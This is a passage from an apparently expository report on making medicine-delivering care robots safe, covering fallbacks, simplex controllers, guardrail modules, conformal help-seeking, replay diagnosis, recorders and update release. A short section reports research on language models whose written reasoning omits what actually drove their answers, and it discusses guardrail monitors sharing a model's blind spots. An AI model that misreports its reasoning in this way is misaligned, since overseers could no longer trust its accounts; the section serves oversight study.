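| Calling for help after a fall | Ceiling cameras are offline | Hours on the floor | Tell the daughter at once and remind the woman to wear her pendant alarm | Speaker, mobile connection |
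| Conversation | The hosted model doesn't reply | An unheard request for help | Show buttons for "taken", "later" and "help" | Touchscreen |

The mobile connection must be separate from the home router, because router failure is one of the most likely reasons for needing a fallback. A fallback that runs twice a year can also stop working without anyone noticing, for example when the daughter changes her telephone number, so the operator should test each fallback by triggering it every few months.

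### Handing control to a simpler controller

A moving robot may need a fallback to start within a fraction of a second. Runtime assurance makes this possible by pairing the robot's usual controller, which may be too complex to check fully, with a much simpler one that engineers have verified. A decision module switches to the simple controller when the complex one is about to take the robot outside its safe limits. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the two controllers need not have the same capabilities. The medicine robot's complex controller might steer it between chairs, while the simple one only slows it down and returns it to a fixed line.

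Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, developed a switching condition for a wheeled robot that must stay within one metre of its path. Before the robot drives, engineers calculate a set A of positions and headings from which the simple controller can bring it back to the path without exceeding the limit. During the drive, the decision module predicts the position and heading x′ to which the complex controller's command would lead:

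If x′ is in A, the robot carries out the command.

If x′ is not in A, the simple controller takes over.

The robot therefore switches to the simple controller while that controller can still keep it within the limit. At 60 centimetres from the path, it may be safe if it is turning back but not if it is heading outwards at full speed.

The prediction has to extend far enough ahead to give the robot time to respond. In an idealised simulation where a fault reversed the complex controller's steering, predicting 0.05 seconds ahead kept the robot within one metre in all 4,000 runs. On the real robot, the same setting let it stray by up to 11.4 metres. Predicting 0.5 seconds ahead was enough in seven of nine set-ups, and 0.75 seconds was enough in all nine, with a maximum deviation of 0.68 metres. A more realistic simulation had suggested that 0.5 seconds would be enough, so a manufacturer should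 set this time by testing the physical robot.

The calculation took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, well within the 50 milliseconds the robot had between commands. The longer prediction was necessary because the simple model of the robot left out effects such as wheel slip.

In a home, the time needed to take over also determines how much space the robot needs. If it travels at speed v, takes t seconds to begin braking and then slows at a constant rate a, it stops after:

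d = vt + v²/(2a)

In an invented example, a robot moving at 0.5 metres per second takes 0.3 seconds to react and then brakes at 0.5 metres per second squared. It travels 0.15 + 0.25 = 0.40 metres before stopping. If a hosted model had to approve the stop, and this raised the reaction time to two seconds, the distance would be 1.25 metres. The emergency stop should therefore run on the robot itself.

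The same reasoning applies to slower functions. Suppose the reminder must reach the woman by 8:15. If the robot needs three minutes to drive to the bedroom and ask, and the daughter may need another ten to answer her telephone and ring the woman, the fallback has to start by 8:02.

The complex controller also has to regain control eventually. Jäger and colleagues allow this only once the robot is close to its path and heading the right way, so that control doesn't switch back and forth. *Reversible Simplex Supervision with Post-Action Debt Accounting for Goal-Reaching RL* (2026) warns that repeated switching can still prevent a robot from making progress with its task. If the medicine robot's fallback returned it to the kitchen each time, it might never reach the bedroom, so the robot should ring the daughter after two failed attempts.

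An ordinary change of plan can also trigger the simple controller. This happened once in the trials by Jäger and colleagues, when replanning suddenly changed the path's curvature. In a separate test, the complex controller was a neural network that had learned from a human driver. The robot stayed within 0.42 metres of its path in three outdoor runs, though the researchers excluded the beginning and end of each run. This is encouraging, but three runs can't show how well the method would work around someone with a walking frame.

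### When both controllers rely on the same sensor

The simulated fault affected only the complex controller's steering, so the simple controller still worked when it took over. A faulty sensor that both controllers use is much harder to handle. Suppose a dirty laser scanner shifts the medicine robot's estimated position by 40 centimetres. The complex controller then follows the wrong line, and the decision module wrongly calculates that the robot is on its path. Even if the simple controller took over, it would follow the same wrong line.

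The slipped mat causes the same problem. A fallback that gives the reminder only when the mat reads "occupied" will fail on the evenings when the woman needs it. The camera is a useful second check only if it doesn't fail at the same time as the mat, which could happen if both shared a power socket.

A good fallback therefore uses a different source of information from the one in doubt. A bumper registers contact even if the map is wrong, and asking aloud can work when both the mat and the camera have failed. The robot can also have a time limit that doesn't depend on any bedroom sensor. If nobody has confirmed the dose by 8:10, it calls the daughter regardless of the mat's reading. She will get some unnecessary calls on evenings when her mother is out, unless someone tells the robot beforehand.

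### Guardrails around foundation models

Runtime assurance works well for limits that engineers can express as numbers, such as a distance of one metre. But a foundation model can produce a plan that respects every physical limit and is still dangerous. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, give the example of handing someone a knife. A collision filter can't detect that the handover is dangerous in context, and a model able to detect this might be too slow to prevent a collision.

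One proposed design puts separate safety modules between the foundation model and the motors. A monitoring layer tracks what the robot perceives, plans and does. A decision gate checks each plan and can reject it or ask the user for clarification, and an action gate checks each movement command and can change or block it. No command can bypass the gates. The modules share no parameters or training objectives with the foundation model, so engineers can test and update them separately.

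Some researchers prefer to train the foundation model itself to behave safely. Kim and colleagues accept that this improves typical behaviour, but point out that nothing then stops the robot when the model fails in an unfamiliar situation. In the tests in a simulated patient room, language models violated medical ethics in more than half of their responses to harmful instructions, which supports this concern. Another option is to add a single external filter, but each existing kind covers only some of the hazards.

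A more serious objection is that several cautious modules can together make a robot useless. If each applies its strictest rule, the robot may reject harmless plans or keep stopping. Stopping can also be dangerous. If a robot is carrying a hot pan and a child walks towards its path, a fixed rule against hot objects near children would make it stop and keep holding the pan as the child approaches.

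Kim and colleagues reply that the gates should coordinate. The action gate could keep the pan one metre from the child instead of the 0.3 metres needed to avoid a collision. The decision gate would let the robot continue as long as the action gate could maintain that distance, so the robot could slow down and put the pan somewhere else. This is sensible, but it makes one gate depend on the other, and both depend on detecting the child. The example is hypothetical, and the paper reports no experiment measuring how much unnecessary caution coordination would prevent.

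Dividing safety between modules can also leave gaps. If the monitoring layer passes on only an overall risk score, the action gate has no information about where the danger is. The proposed remedy is to pass on details, such as the area where a person might be. That doesn't help with a hazard that no module is responsible for checking. In the medicine robot, the decision gate might check that a dose is due and the action gate might check that the robot keeps its distance, while neither checks whether the woman has already taken a tablet from an old packet. The paper recommends giving modules non-overlapping responsibilities, which makes them easier to test but makes such gaps more likely. For the worst hazards, some overlap is probably worthwhile, even if it makes the robot more cautious.

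The researchers acknowledge that a guardrail may make the same mistakes as the model it checks if both learned from similar data, and that a large model may take too long to approve a plan. Some guardrails don't need a model. For example, a dispenser that stays locked until the next dose is due won't release a second dose early, however the language model interprets "I dropped it".

### Keeping the usual plan unless another is clearly better

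Guardrails do nothing about a robot that alternates between two safe routes. A switching margin can prevent this by keeping the current plan unless another scores better by a set amount. If the current plan scores C, the best alternative scores N and the margin is m, the robot switches only when:

N − C > m

In the earlier route calculation, a new sensor lowered the hall route's score to 0.931, and the robot switched to the living-room route, which scored 0.936. With a switching margin of 0.01, the robot stays on the hall route because the difference is only 0.005. If the hall route's score falls to 0.912, the difference is 0.024 and the robot switches.

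The margin also makes the robot less sensitive to noise. With a margin of 0.01, the middle edge's estimated success probability has to fall by about 0.0155, rather than 0.0052, before the robot leaves the hall. If the estimates vary from evening to evening with a standard deviation of 0.005, unjustified switches from the hall drop from about one a week to about one every three years.

But the margin also slows the robot's response to real change. Suppose the hall is gradually filling with boxes and its score falls by 0.002 each evening from 0.941. The robot switches on the third evening without a margin and on the eighth with a margin of 0.01. Until then, if the scores are accurate, staying in the hall causes at most one additional failed delivery per 100 evenings. A larger margin would permit more failures and a longer delay.

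Applying the same margin in both directions creates another problem. After the robot has switched to the living-room route, it will return to the hall only if the hall scores more than 0.946. The hall's normal score is 0.941, so the margin meant to prevent plan instability would cause it, by keeping the robot on the living-room route even after someone had removed the boxes. The manufacturer can avoid this by designating the hall as the usual route and letting the robot return as soon as the hall scores at least as well as the living room.

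Margins are for choosing between plans that safely achieve the same thing, and they should never delay a stop or a call for help. Searches found no test of margins between whole plans in a care robot. The closest evidence comes from Jäger and colleagues, who varied how far inside the safe set their robot had to be before the complex controller regained control. This made no consistent difference, probably because their robot's safe set was already large.

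### Asking a person for help

A robot can also resolve doubt by asking a person. Deciding when to ask is difficult because a language model may be confident even when it is wrong. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) used conformal prediction in *Robots That Ask For Help*. This statistical method uses examples with known answers to set how confident a robot must be to act without asking.

Suppose an engineer collects 99 of the woman's remarks about her tablet and labels each with the right command: wait, return later or record a refusal. For each remark, the engineer subtracts the model's confidence in the right command from 1, then sorts the 99 results from lowest to highest. For a 95% target, the cut-off is the 95th result, because (99 + 1) × 0.95 = 95. If that result is 0.85, the robot considers every command for which the model's confidence is at least 0.15.

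When she says "I'll take it later", the model might give "return later" 0.80, "wait" 0.12 and "refusal" 0.08. Only "return later" reaches 0.15, so the robot carries it out. For "not now", the values might be 0.52, 0.12 and 0.36. Both "return later" and "refusal" reach 0.15, so the robot asks whether she wants it to come back or would rather skip the tablet.

If new remarks come from the same conditions as the examples, the right command is among those considered at least 95% of the time. Like the failure detectors' false-alarm rates, this figure is an average over possible sets of examples. Ren and colleagues used 400 examples and adjusted the cut-off to be 99% sure that their particular set would reach the target.

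The robots often asked for help. In a toy food sorting task with a success target of 75%, the robot asked for help in 58% of steps and 92% of trials. It completed 74% of tasks, compared with 38% without help. In an office kitchen, with a target of 85%, it asked for help in 67% of cases. It chose the right plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of tasks, because the guarantee doesn't cover dropped objects and other movement failures.

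Changing the language model can make a robot ask for help more often. When GPT-3.5 replaced the original model in a test without the physical robot, the method still met its target but asked for help in 86% of cases. After an update to the medicine robot's hosted model, the manufacturer should therefore recalculate the cut-off and check how often the robot asks for help.

The guarantee assumes that the robot perceives its surroundings correctly, that new situations resemble the examples, and that people answer accurately. The woman may not remember whether she has taken her tablet, so the robot should check the dispenser or ask her daughter. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the statistical assumption is also less plausible when a task has several steps. Ren and colleagues allow for this by calibrating on whole sequences of steps, but these sequences can also change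 in a household.

A later paper, *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025), reduced the number of questions by training a model to leave fewer options open. In a simulated grid world with a 95% target, questions fell from 12.7% to 9.7% of steps, although about half the missions still needed at least one. The same model asked questions in only 1% of steps at an 85% target but in 13.3% at 96%. Operators should therefore reserve strict targets for decisions that could cause serious harm.

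The robot also has to ask for the right kind of help. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) add a "none of the above" option to distinguish ambiguous requests from tasks the robot can't do. If several actions seem plausible, the robot asks a question, but if only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to intervene. The medicine robot should therefore ask the woman a question if she says "not now", but call someone who can open the dispenser if it jams.

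### How questions and false warnings reduce engagement

Unnecessary questions can make people more likely to ignore later ones. Menon, in *1.2.1 Considering human/machine interactions*, explains why this is a safety problem for care robots. A robot can remind someone to take a tablet or turn off the oven, but the person still has to do it, and may ignore the robot or switch it off if it interrupts too often or behaves inappropriately. Menon cites research in which drivers wanted to be able to turn off an irritating speed warning even when they agreed that it was useful.

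Suppose the woman takes one dose a day, the medicine robot delivers 99% of its reminders, and she acts on 98% of those. She misses about 11 doses a year. If false warnings and repeated questions lead her to act on only 90% of the reminders she receives, she misses about 40. Raising the delivery rate from 99% to 99.9%, with her still acting on 98%, would prevent only about three missed doses a year. These figures are invented, and Menon's guidance gives none, but they show why a monitor that catches a few more faults can still leave the woman worse off.

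Menon recommends that when engagement falls below a set level, the robot should drop, delay or quieten its less important prompts so that the person still responds to the critical ones. An offer of food or drink is one example of a prompt to drop, but dropping it may be wrong for someone who forgets to drink, so the care team should decide which prompts the robot can omit. The robot should also report each prompt it drops so that the daughter can tell a deliberate omission from a fault.

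## Finding out why a plan changed when the algorithm is hard to interpret

If the daughter finds the evening dose still in the dispenser and the robot has reported no dropped prompt, somebody has to find out why the reminder disappeared. The cause may be the part of the robot people understand least, usually a learned model, and people often suspect it. But an algorithm that is hard to interpret isn't necessarily unstable, and the two problems need different remedies.

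### Whether opacity causes instability

An algorithm's opacity can't change a robot's plan by itself. Two robots with identical software make the same plans when given the same inputs and random numbers, even if one manufacturer publishes every rule and weight and the other keeps them secret. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses "black box" both for models that a company keeps secret and for models that are too complicated for anyone to comprehend. Understanding either kind of model wouldn't change its output.

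Readable planners can also be unstable. Anyone can check the medicine robot's route calculation by hand, yet a fall of 0.0052 in one probability sent the robot through the living room. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) used a planner that works from written rules about what each action requires and what it changes. In most of the paper's delivery problems, altering a single rule meant the original plan was no longer the best. Altering a rule is a bigger change than a slightly low sensor reading, so the result doesn't show how often a robot with a readable planner would change its plans in a home.

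A more plausible claim is that the hardest models to interpret are also the most sensitive to small changes in their input. In tests of vision-language-action models, success could depend on a capital letter or the angle of a camera. But the models acquired that sensitivity in training, so publishing their weights would not remove it.

Opacity makes a change of plan harder to foresee, diagnose and explain. An engineer can calculate how close the route planner is to switching, but has to test an opaque model one input at a time. Two models with the same test score can also behave differently in a home. Faults in an opaque model may go unrepaired for longer, so the robot may become less reliable over the years. Rudin describes a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, in which the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting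 the results helped much more, because it led the team to correct the data.

### Replaying the evening

An engineer can find out which component changed a plan, without understanding how any of them works, by rerunning the same evening with old and new versions of each component and comparing the plans. The engineer should first ask the woman and her daughter whether anything in the house or the woman's routine has changed, because the new plan may be correct.

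The engineer then copies the logs before anyone restarts or updates the robot, and replays the evening twice, once with all the old components and once with all the new ones. The old set-up should produce the reminder and the new one should omit it. If both omit it, the cause is in that evening's inputs or in something missing from the list of changes. If both produce it, the replay has left out something that mattered, and swapping components would be pointless until the engineer finds it.

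Suppose that in the same week the mat firm and the camera company updated their software, the pharmacy changed its record format, and the vendor replaced the language model. As in the earlier example, the evidence that the woman is in bed must reach 0.7. Before the updates, the mat contributed 0.6, the camera 0.3 and the late hour 0.2. Now the mat contributes only 0.3 and the camera nothing. The robot also can't read the dose time in the new record format, and it needs that time to give a reminder.

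Four components with two versions each give 2⁴ = 16 combinations. In this invented example the language model makes no difference, so eight rows are enough to show the results:

| Mat software | Camera software | Care record | Evidence that she is in bed | Dose time readable | Reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | Old | 1.1 | Yes | Yes |
| New | Old | Old | 0.8 | Yes | Yes |
| Old | New | Old | 0.8 | Yes | Yes |
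| New | New | Old | 0.5 | Yes | No |
| Old | Old | New | 1.1 | No | No |
| New | Old | New | 0.8 | No | No |
| Old | New | New | 0.8 | No | No |
| New | New | New | 0.5 | No | No |

The engineer starts from the new set-up and restores one component at a time. The reminder stays missing all four times, which could wrongly suggest that none of the updates was responsible. Adding one update at a time to the old set-up reveals the problem with the care record. But repairing only the record still leaves the woman without a reminder, because the mat and camera updates together also prevent it.

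Single swaps in both directions, plus the two complete set-ups, cover 10 of the 16 combinations. The other six each contain two old and two new components. In this case, they show that the engineer must restore the record and either the mat software or the camera software. Replaying other evenings can show which of the two to restore. When the light is off and the camera contributes nothing, the old mat software still gives 0.8 but the new version gives only 0.5, so it is better to restore the mat software.

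Ten changed components would give 1,024 combinations. The engineer could start by swapping one component at a time, in both directions, then test pairs that the data-source inventory lists as affecting the same decision.

Some components are hard to restore. The old mat software needs raw pressure readings, so a log of only "occupied" or "empty" is not enough. If the vendor has withdrawn the old language model, the engineer can substitute one of its recorded replies. This shows whether the reply changed the plan, but not why the new model replied differently.

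Randomness can also mislead the engineer. If a model's output differs in 7% of repeats, ten reruns of an unchanged set-up have about an even chance of including at least one different output. The engineer therefore has to repeat each combination and compare how often the reminder disappears. Replay is also limited when the robot moves. If the replayed robot turns into the living room, laser readings recorded in the hall no longer apply, and the engineer needs a simulator for the rest of the trip.

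Searches found no published trial of this procedure on a care robot. The closest method is why-because analysis, which *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) proposes for accidents with social robots. Investigators list what happened and what should have happened but didn't, then link causes to effects. They check each link by asking whether the effect would have occurred without the cause.

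The paper applies this to a fictional woman, Rose, who falls in her kitchen and whose robot fails to raise the alarm. Repeated disinfecting has damaged the robot's sensors, and its connection to the smart-home hub keeps dropping out. Rose isn't wearing her alarm bracelet, which would have needed the same hub, and she is too weak for the robot to hear her from a distance. An investigator who found the damaged sensors and repaired only those would have left Rose without a working alarm, because the robot also needed the hub.

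### What the robot has to record

Replay works only if the robot recorded enough that evening. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a draft standard for a recorder modelled on those in aircraft. The recorder logs what a robot senses, decides and does, with the date and time. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't affect the robot's behaviour.

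The draft is a useful starting point, but a recorder could comply with it and still not support a replay:

| What to record | Why a replay needs it | What the 2022 draft includes |
|---|---|---|
| Raw inputs and their times | To rerun the evening | The time is required; sensor readings, images and sound are optional |
| Version of each component | To restore the old one | The robot's version is optional; sensors and models have no version fields |
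| Random seeds, the numbers that start a random sequence | To repeat the same random choices | No field |
| Candidate plans and their scores | To see how close the decision was | The chosen decision and its reason are optional; alternatives have no field |

Manufacturers can define extra fields, so they could add the missing items without waiting for a new draft. For speech, the 2020 paper recommends keeping both the raw audio and the recognised text. An engineer could then tell whether the robot misheard "I'll have it" or heard it correctly and chose the wrong command.

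Recorders with limited storage overwrite their oldest records. Aircraft recorders typically keep 17 to 25 hours of data, and some car recorders keep only 30 seconds. If the daughter notices on Sunday that the reminders stopped on Wednesday, a recorder with one day of storage will have already overwritten Wednesday evening's records. Version numbers, scores and short messages take up little space, so the robot could keep them for months even if it deletes images after a few days.

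A recorder that discards small changes to save space can lose the evidence of why a plan changed. *Deploying Robots in Everyday Environments* (Mitrevski, Thoduka and colleagues, 2022) describes an early recorder for robots that move beds and trolleys in hospitals, where a technician often has to diagnose faults remotely. The recorder is designed to have a separate power supply and to copy its data to a server when the robot returns to charge. Its filters can discard changes that seem too small to matter. This is reasonable for a motor temperature, but when two routes are almost tied, a tiny change may explain why the robot's plan changed.

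### Garmi's recorder and the privacy of the bedroom

The best-documented recorder for a care robot belongs to Garmi, a humanoid developed at the Technical University of Munich. According to the university's *Robotics in nursing care*, the recorder saves all interactions with the robot and replays them in a virtual, anonymised form. After a rehabilitation session, for example, staff could watch a reconstruction of what the robot and the patient did. In *Data Recording for Responsible Robotics*, Skerlj, Braun and colleagues (2023) based the recorder's requirements on interviews, fieldwork, and legal and ethical analysis, and wanted people without technical training to be able to use it.

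A recorder like this can settle arguments about what happened, such as whether the robot or the patient moved first. To find out why the robot moved, an engineer also needs the software versions and the scores.

Recording everything creates a privacy problem in a bedroom, especially when the person has dementia and may forget that the robot is recording. Visitors may not know that it is. *Beyond the Metal Flesh* (Boch, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) lists data privacy versus efficiency among three ethical trade-offs for care robots. Replacing people with virtual figures helps protect privacy, but it can also hide the fault. If the software draws the figures from the robot's own estimate, and that estimate wrongly shows an empty bed, the reconstruction will too. Somebody would need the original image to find the mistake.

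One compromise is to store encrypted raw images and sound on the robot for a few days, and to keep them longer only after an incident. The woman, or whoever acts for her, could decide who may open them. This does not help when nobody notices a change until the recordings have been deleted, but it avoids keeping months of bedroom video in case a reminder goes missing.

Respess, Blalock and Lobaton argue in *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots* that a care robot's language model should run locally and offline to protect its user's data. This can also help with diagnosis, because a local model stays the same until somebody replaces it, and an engineer can keep the old version to rerun past cases.

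### Readable models and after-the-fact explanations

Replay can trace a change to the language model or the fall detector, but it can't show what went wrong inside either one. Rudin recommends using models that people can understand. The usual alternative is to explain a model's output with a second model that approximates it. Rudin argues that such an explanation can't be completely faithful, because if it were, it could replace the original. An explanation that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and engineers then have two models to troubleshoot.

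Rudin argues that readable models can be as accurate as opaque ones when the data consist of a few meaningful quantities, contrary to the usual objection, and cites a model with three rules, based on age and past crimes, that predicted reoffending as accurately as a proprietary system. The medicine robot's reminder decision uses similar data, such as the dose time and the mat's reading, so there is little reason to make it opaque. Readable models are harder to build for speech and camera images. Rudin thinks developers can build some interpretability into vision models without losing accuracy, but a more readable fall detector would not be worth using if it missed more falls.

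A readable model can also make people less careful. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, a report on a 2020 talk by the computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi, describes a study in which people who could see a model's formula were less likely to catch its obvious errors than people who got no explanation. Ghassemi concluded that explanations are useful for auditing a model, while doctors mainly need to know when it is likely to be wrong. A readable reminder rule is therefore a strong choice for the engineer, but showing it to the daughter may not help her notice a mistake.

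*Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) summarises a related criticism made by Ghassemi and colleagues in 2021, that after-the-fact explanations can help people study a model's general behaviour but not judge a single decision. Users often can't tell whether an explanation makes sense, so they rely on intuition. Rudin gives the example of maps that highlight the areas of a picture a model used. The highlighted areas were nearly the same whether the map was meant to explain why the picture might show a husky or why it might show a flute.

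Cinà and colleagues reply that the problem mostly affects data such as images, where a single pixel means nothing by itself. A blood glucose value has a clear meaning, so a doctor can judge whether it should matter. By the same reasoning, the daughter can check "the mat registered an empty bed" by looking at the mat, but she can't check a coloured patch on a bedroom photograph.

This is a good reply, but an explanation can be easy to understand and still be wrong about the model. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026) lists instability and limited fidelity among the weaknesses of after-the-fact explanation methods, and *To explain or not to explain?* warns that clinicians may mistake a correlation for a cause. An engineer can treat the explanation as a hypothesis and test it by replay. If the explanation identifies the mat as the cause, restoring the old mat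 software should bring back the reminder, unless another change is also blocking it.

Cinà and colleagues argue that a hospital can demand both explanations and thorough testing. They are answering some critics who would rely on testing alone, since doctors already use drugs that work for unknown reasons. The case is even stronger for a care robot, because after an unannounced update the operator needs to diagnose a robot that nobody has tested in its present form.

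### Explanations that start from the carer's expectations

A carer usually wants to know why the robot didn't do what she expected, rather than how its planner works. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore treat an explanation as a correction to the person's understanding of the situation. In their example, a Fetch robot has to tuck in its arm and crouch before it moves, or it may topple over. The tucking looks pointless to someone who doesn't know this, but telling them "the arm must be tucked before moving" is enough to make the plan seem reasonable.

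In mathematical terms, the robot has made a plan π, and H is the person's model of the task. C(π, H) is the cost of the plan according to that model, and C*(H) is the cost of the cheapest plan in it. The plan needs explaining if C(π, H) is greater than C*(H). The shortest complete explanation is the smallest set of corrections that turns H into a new model H′ in which:

C(π, H′) = C*(H′)

The corrections must agree with the robot's own model. In two sets of test problems, where the two models differed in ten ways, the shortest explanation needed one to three corrections. In the delivery problems, it needed four or all five of the possible corrections, so it was little or no shorter than a full list. Finding the shortest explanation can also be slow. For one problem, it took 18 seconds with three differences but almost two hours with ten.

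The experiments involved no people, and they assumed that the robot had an exact copy of the person's model and that the person could plan as well as a computer. The shortest explanation may also not be the most helpful. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that users valued some explanations more than others that were equivalent in theory.

A more serious weakness of the method is that an unstable robot can replace a person's true belief with a false one. Suppose the medicine robot detours because its map still shows the walking frame in the hall, although the woman has moved it. The shortest explanation is "the hall is blocked", but she correctly believes it is clear. Chakraborti and colleagues allow for a conversation in which the person corrects the robot instead. That could work well with the daughter, but a woman with memory problems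 might believe the robot. The robot should therefore describe what it has detected ("my map has something in the hall") and ask whether that is right.

Carers can also ask about an alternative. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021), a user's question adds a constraint to the planning problem. If the daughter asks why the robot didn't use the hall, the planner makes a new plan that must use it, and she can compare the two. In the earlier example with the new hall sensor, the hall route has a 93.1% chance of success and the living-room route 93.6%. The robot therefore changed its route to gain half a percentage point in its chance of success, which is a good reason to report the detour.

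### When a language model gives its own reasons

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text may be a poor guide to what produced the answer. For example, the medicine robot's log might contain "She says she has already taken it, so I will record a refusal", but that may not explain why the robot issued the command. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews experiments in which models followed a hint in the prompt but left it out of their written reasoning. It also cites evidence that models can keep writing their reasoning long after they have settled on an answer.

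More encouragingly, the same review cites two studies in which written reasoning tended to be faithful when a model needed it to do the task well. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes faithfulness as depending on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. A vendor's general assurance is therefore little help in judging whether a particular robot's written reasoning about medicine is faithful.

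An engineer can test whether the logged reasoning produced the command. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) sets out three conditions for faithful reasoning. The reasoning must be enough to determine the answer, it must include everything in the prompt that affected the answer, and changing the reasoning must change the answer. If the engineer edits the logged reasoning to "She hasn't taken it yet" and the model still records a refusal, the written reason probably didn't produce the command.

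The engineer can also change the input. *Position* (2026), a paper on making language models more consistent, describes tests that alter the factor presented as decisive in the model's reasoning and check whether the answer changes accordingly. For the medicine robot, this means replacing "I've had it" with "I haven't had it" and rerunning the request. These tests need many repeats, for the same reason that a replay does, and a pass on one remark doesn't show that the model's reasons are reliable for others.

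### Looking inside robot models

A vision-language-action model may not output any explanation for its movements, so researchers have begun to examine its activations, the numbers it calculates internally between input and movement. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) recorded the activations of the model π0.5 during one task and injected them while the model was viewing the scene for another task. The model repeated the first task's movement in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. On a physical arm, the injected activations redirected the robot in all 26 attempts in one orientation and 18 of 26 in another, while random activations never redirected it.

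This is a swap test inside the model, and it shows that the activations control the movement. Grant and colleagues think the result also explains why these models handle small changes badly: they tie a movement to a particular scene. However, the method requires access to the model's internals, which a vendor may refuse. It also doesn't translate the activations into reasons that a carer could use.

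*Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) found relatively little work on interpreting robot models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (October 2026) reported no earlier study that had systematically traced how these models process different kinds of changed instruction. It also describes a finding by Grant and colleagues that, across five models, averaging activations over a sequence gave a summary that looked accurate but had lost the information needed to act. For now, an operator who needs to know why a plan changed should expect to learn more from good logs and old software versions than from interpretability methods.

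### What to tell the carer, the engineer and the investigator

The robot in the fictional accident reported its lost connection by asking for help aloud, but Rose probably didn't understand the problem, and nobody who could have fixed it was there. Winfield and colleagues recommend that such a robot alert a maintenance engineer instead.

The daughter needs to know whether her mother is safe and what to do tonight. For the reminder that disappeared after four updates, the support line could write: "The robot did not remind your mother on Wednesday. Please ring her at eight every evening until we confirm the repair." It can add the cause once the replay is complete. A guess that sounds certain before then could lead her to move the mat and stop worrying. *A Proposed Participatory Framework for Explainable AI in mHealth* notes that common explanation methods mainly suit developers and data scientists.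 The support line can test its message by asking a few relatives what they would do after reading it.

The engineer needs the technical details that the daughter's message leaves out: the raw readings, the old and new versions, the evidence totals of 1.1 and 0.5, and the result of every combination. The report should also list the combinations nobody ran and the inputs missing from the log. Otherwise the next engineer may assume that the language model is harmless on every evening, even though the replay covered only one.

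An investigator has to establish what happened, why, and how to prevent it from happening again. This requires the engineer's results and a timeline of who made each update, whom they told and when somebody first noticed the missing dose. It also requires statements from the woman and her visitors, since the log may be wrong about who was in the bedroom. In aviation, safety investigators work separately from those who assign blame, so that people will speak openly. If care investigations did the same, a carer who moved the mat would be more likely to mention it.

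Investigators have practised this kind of inquiry with care robots only in staged accidents. In July 2022, the research project RoboTIPS had five volunteers act out an accident with a Pepper robot that carried a recorder, and two investigators then examined the accident. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar exercise in which investigators combined interviews with recorded data. The Pepper robot followed a predefined behaviour, so the RoboTIPS exercise tested the investigation process more than anyone's ability to find an unknown software fault. In a real home, the family might depend on the manufacturer's goodwill to learn what went wrong, so families have good reason to agree on access to the logs before the robot arrives.

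## Approving updates and meeting the legal duties

After the replay, the engineer restores the old mat software and the reminders return. The mat firm will eventually release another version, perhaps with a security fix the household needs, and someone will have to decide whether to install it. Repairs are changes too and can introduce new faults, so an operator needs one procedure for all changes to software, models and data sources. The operator also has to know which changes need a regulator's approval.

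### From a proposed change to a full release

*Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes how to release a new model to a fleet of robots that open vials in a laboratory. The procedure is an example, and the monograph reports no results from using it, but most of the steps suit a care robot. The manufacturer and the operator classify the change, replay recorded cases, run the new version beside the old one without acting on its output, release it to a few robots, watch them, and extend the release or roll it back.

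The class of a change should depend on the worst decision it could alter, not on how much code it touches. The inventory of data sources lists those decisions. For the medicine robot, an invented classification might look like this:

| Change | Decision it could alter | Least testing before full release |
|---|---|---|
| New games on the touchscreen | None, if the reminder still interrupts them | Replay and one supervised evening |
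| New floor map | Route | Replay and a week of watching |
| New mat software | Whether to give the reminder | All the steps |
| New language model | Wait, return later or record a refusal | All the steps, using the woman's own phrases |
| New format for dose times | Which dose to bring, and when | All the steps, and a pharmacist checks every converted time |
| Urgent security fix | Possibly any | Replay the same day, then release and watch closely |

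For the replay, the manufacturer runs recorded evenings through both versions and compares the plans. It should not reuse the recordings its developers worked with, because a version will do well on evenings it was tuned on.

The manufacturer also has to test the whole configuration, not only the part that changed. For example, if a new navigation model gives distances in centimetres and an old controller reads them as millimetres, the robot will travel only a tenth of the intended distance. The monograph recommends a release manifest that lists the model's weights, input processing and command units, along with the controller settings, firmware and supported hardware. Each robot also needs its own calibration, because two cameras with the same part number can sit at slightly different angles.

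During silent running, or shadow deployment, the new version receives the same live data as the old one and makes its own plan, but only the old version controls the robot. This tests the new version on this month's data without putting the woman at risk. However, it shows only what the new version would have decided, not what would have followed. If the new version planned to ask her a question, for example, nobody would learn her answer. The silent version must also have no way to act, including by changing the care record. If it marked a dose as delivered there, the working version might skip that dose.

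Whether the first release reveals a fault depends on how many robots receive it, how long it runs and which robots are chosen. If an update makes each robot miss one daily reminder in 100, ten robots have about a three in four chance of missing at least one in two weeks, and a 95% chance in a month. If the fault occurs only with an older mat that one home in ten has, there is a 35% chance that none of ten randomly chosen homes will have one. The manufacturer should therefore make sure the first release includes every hardware version.

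It is safest to release an update first to homes where a carer can phone if something goes wrong, but those homes are the least like the homes of people who live alone. When the update reaches people who live alone, the support line should watch their robots as closely as it watched the first ten.

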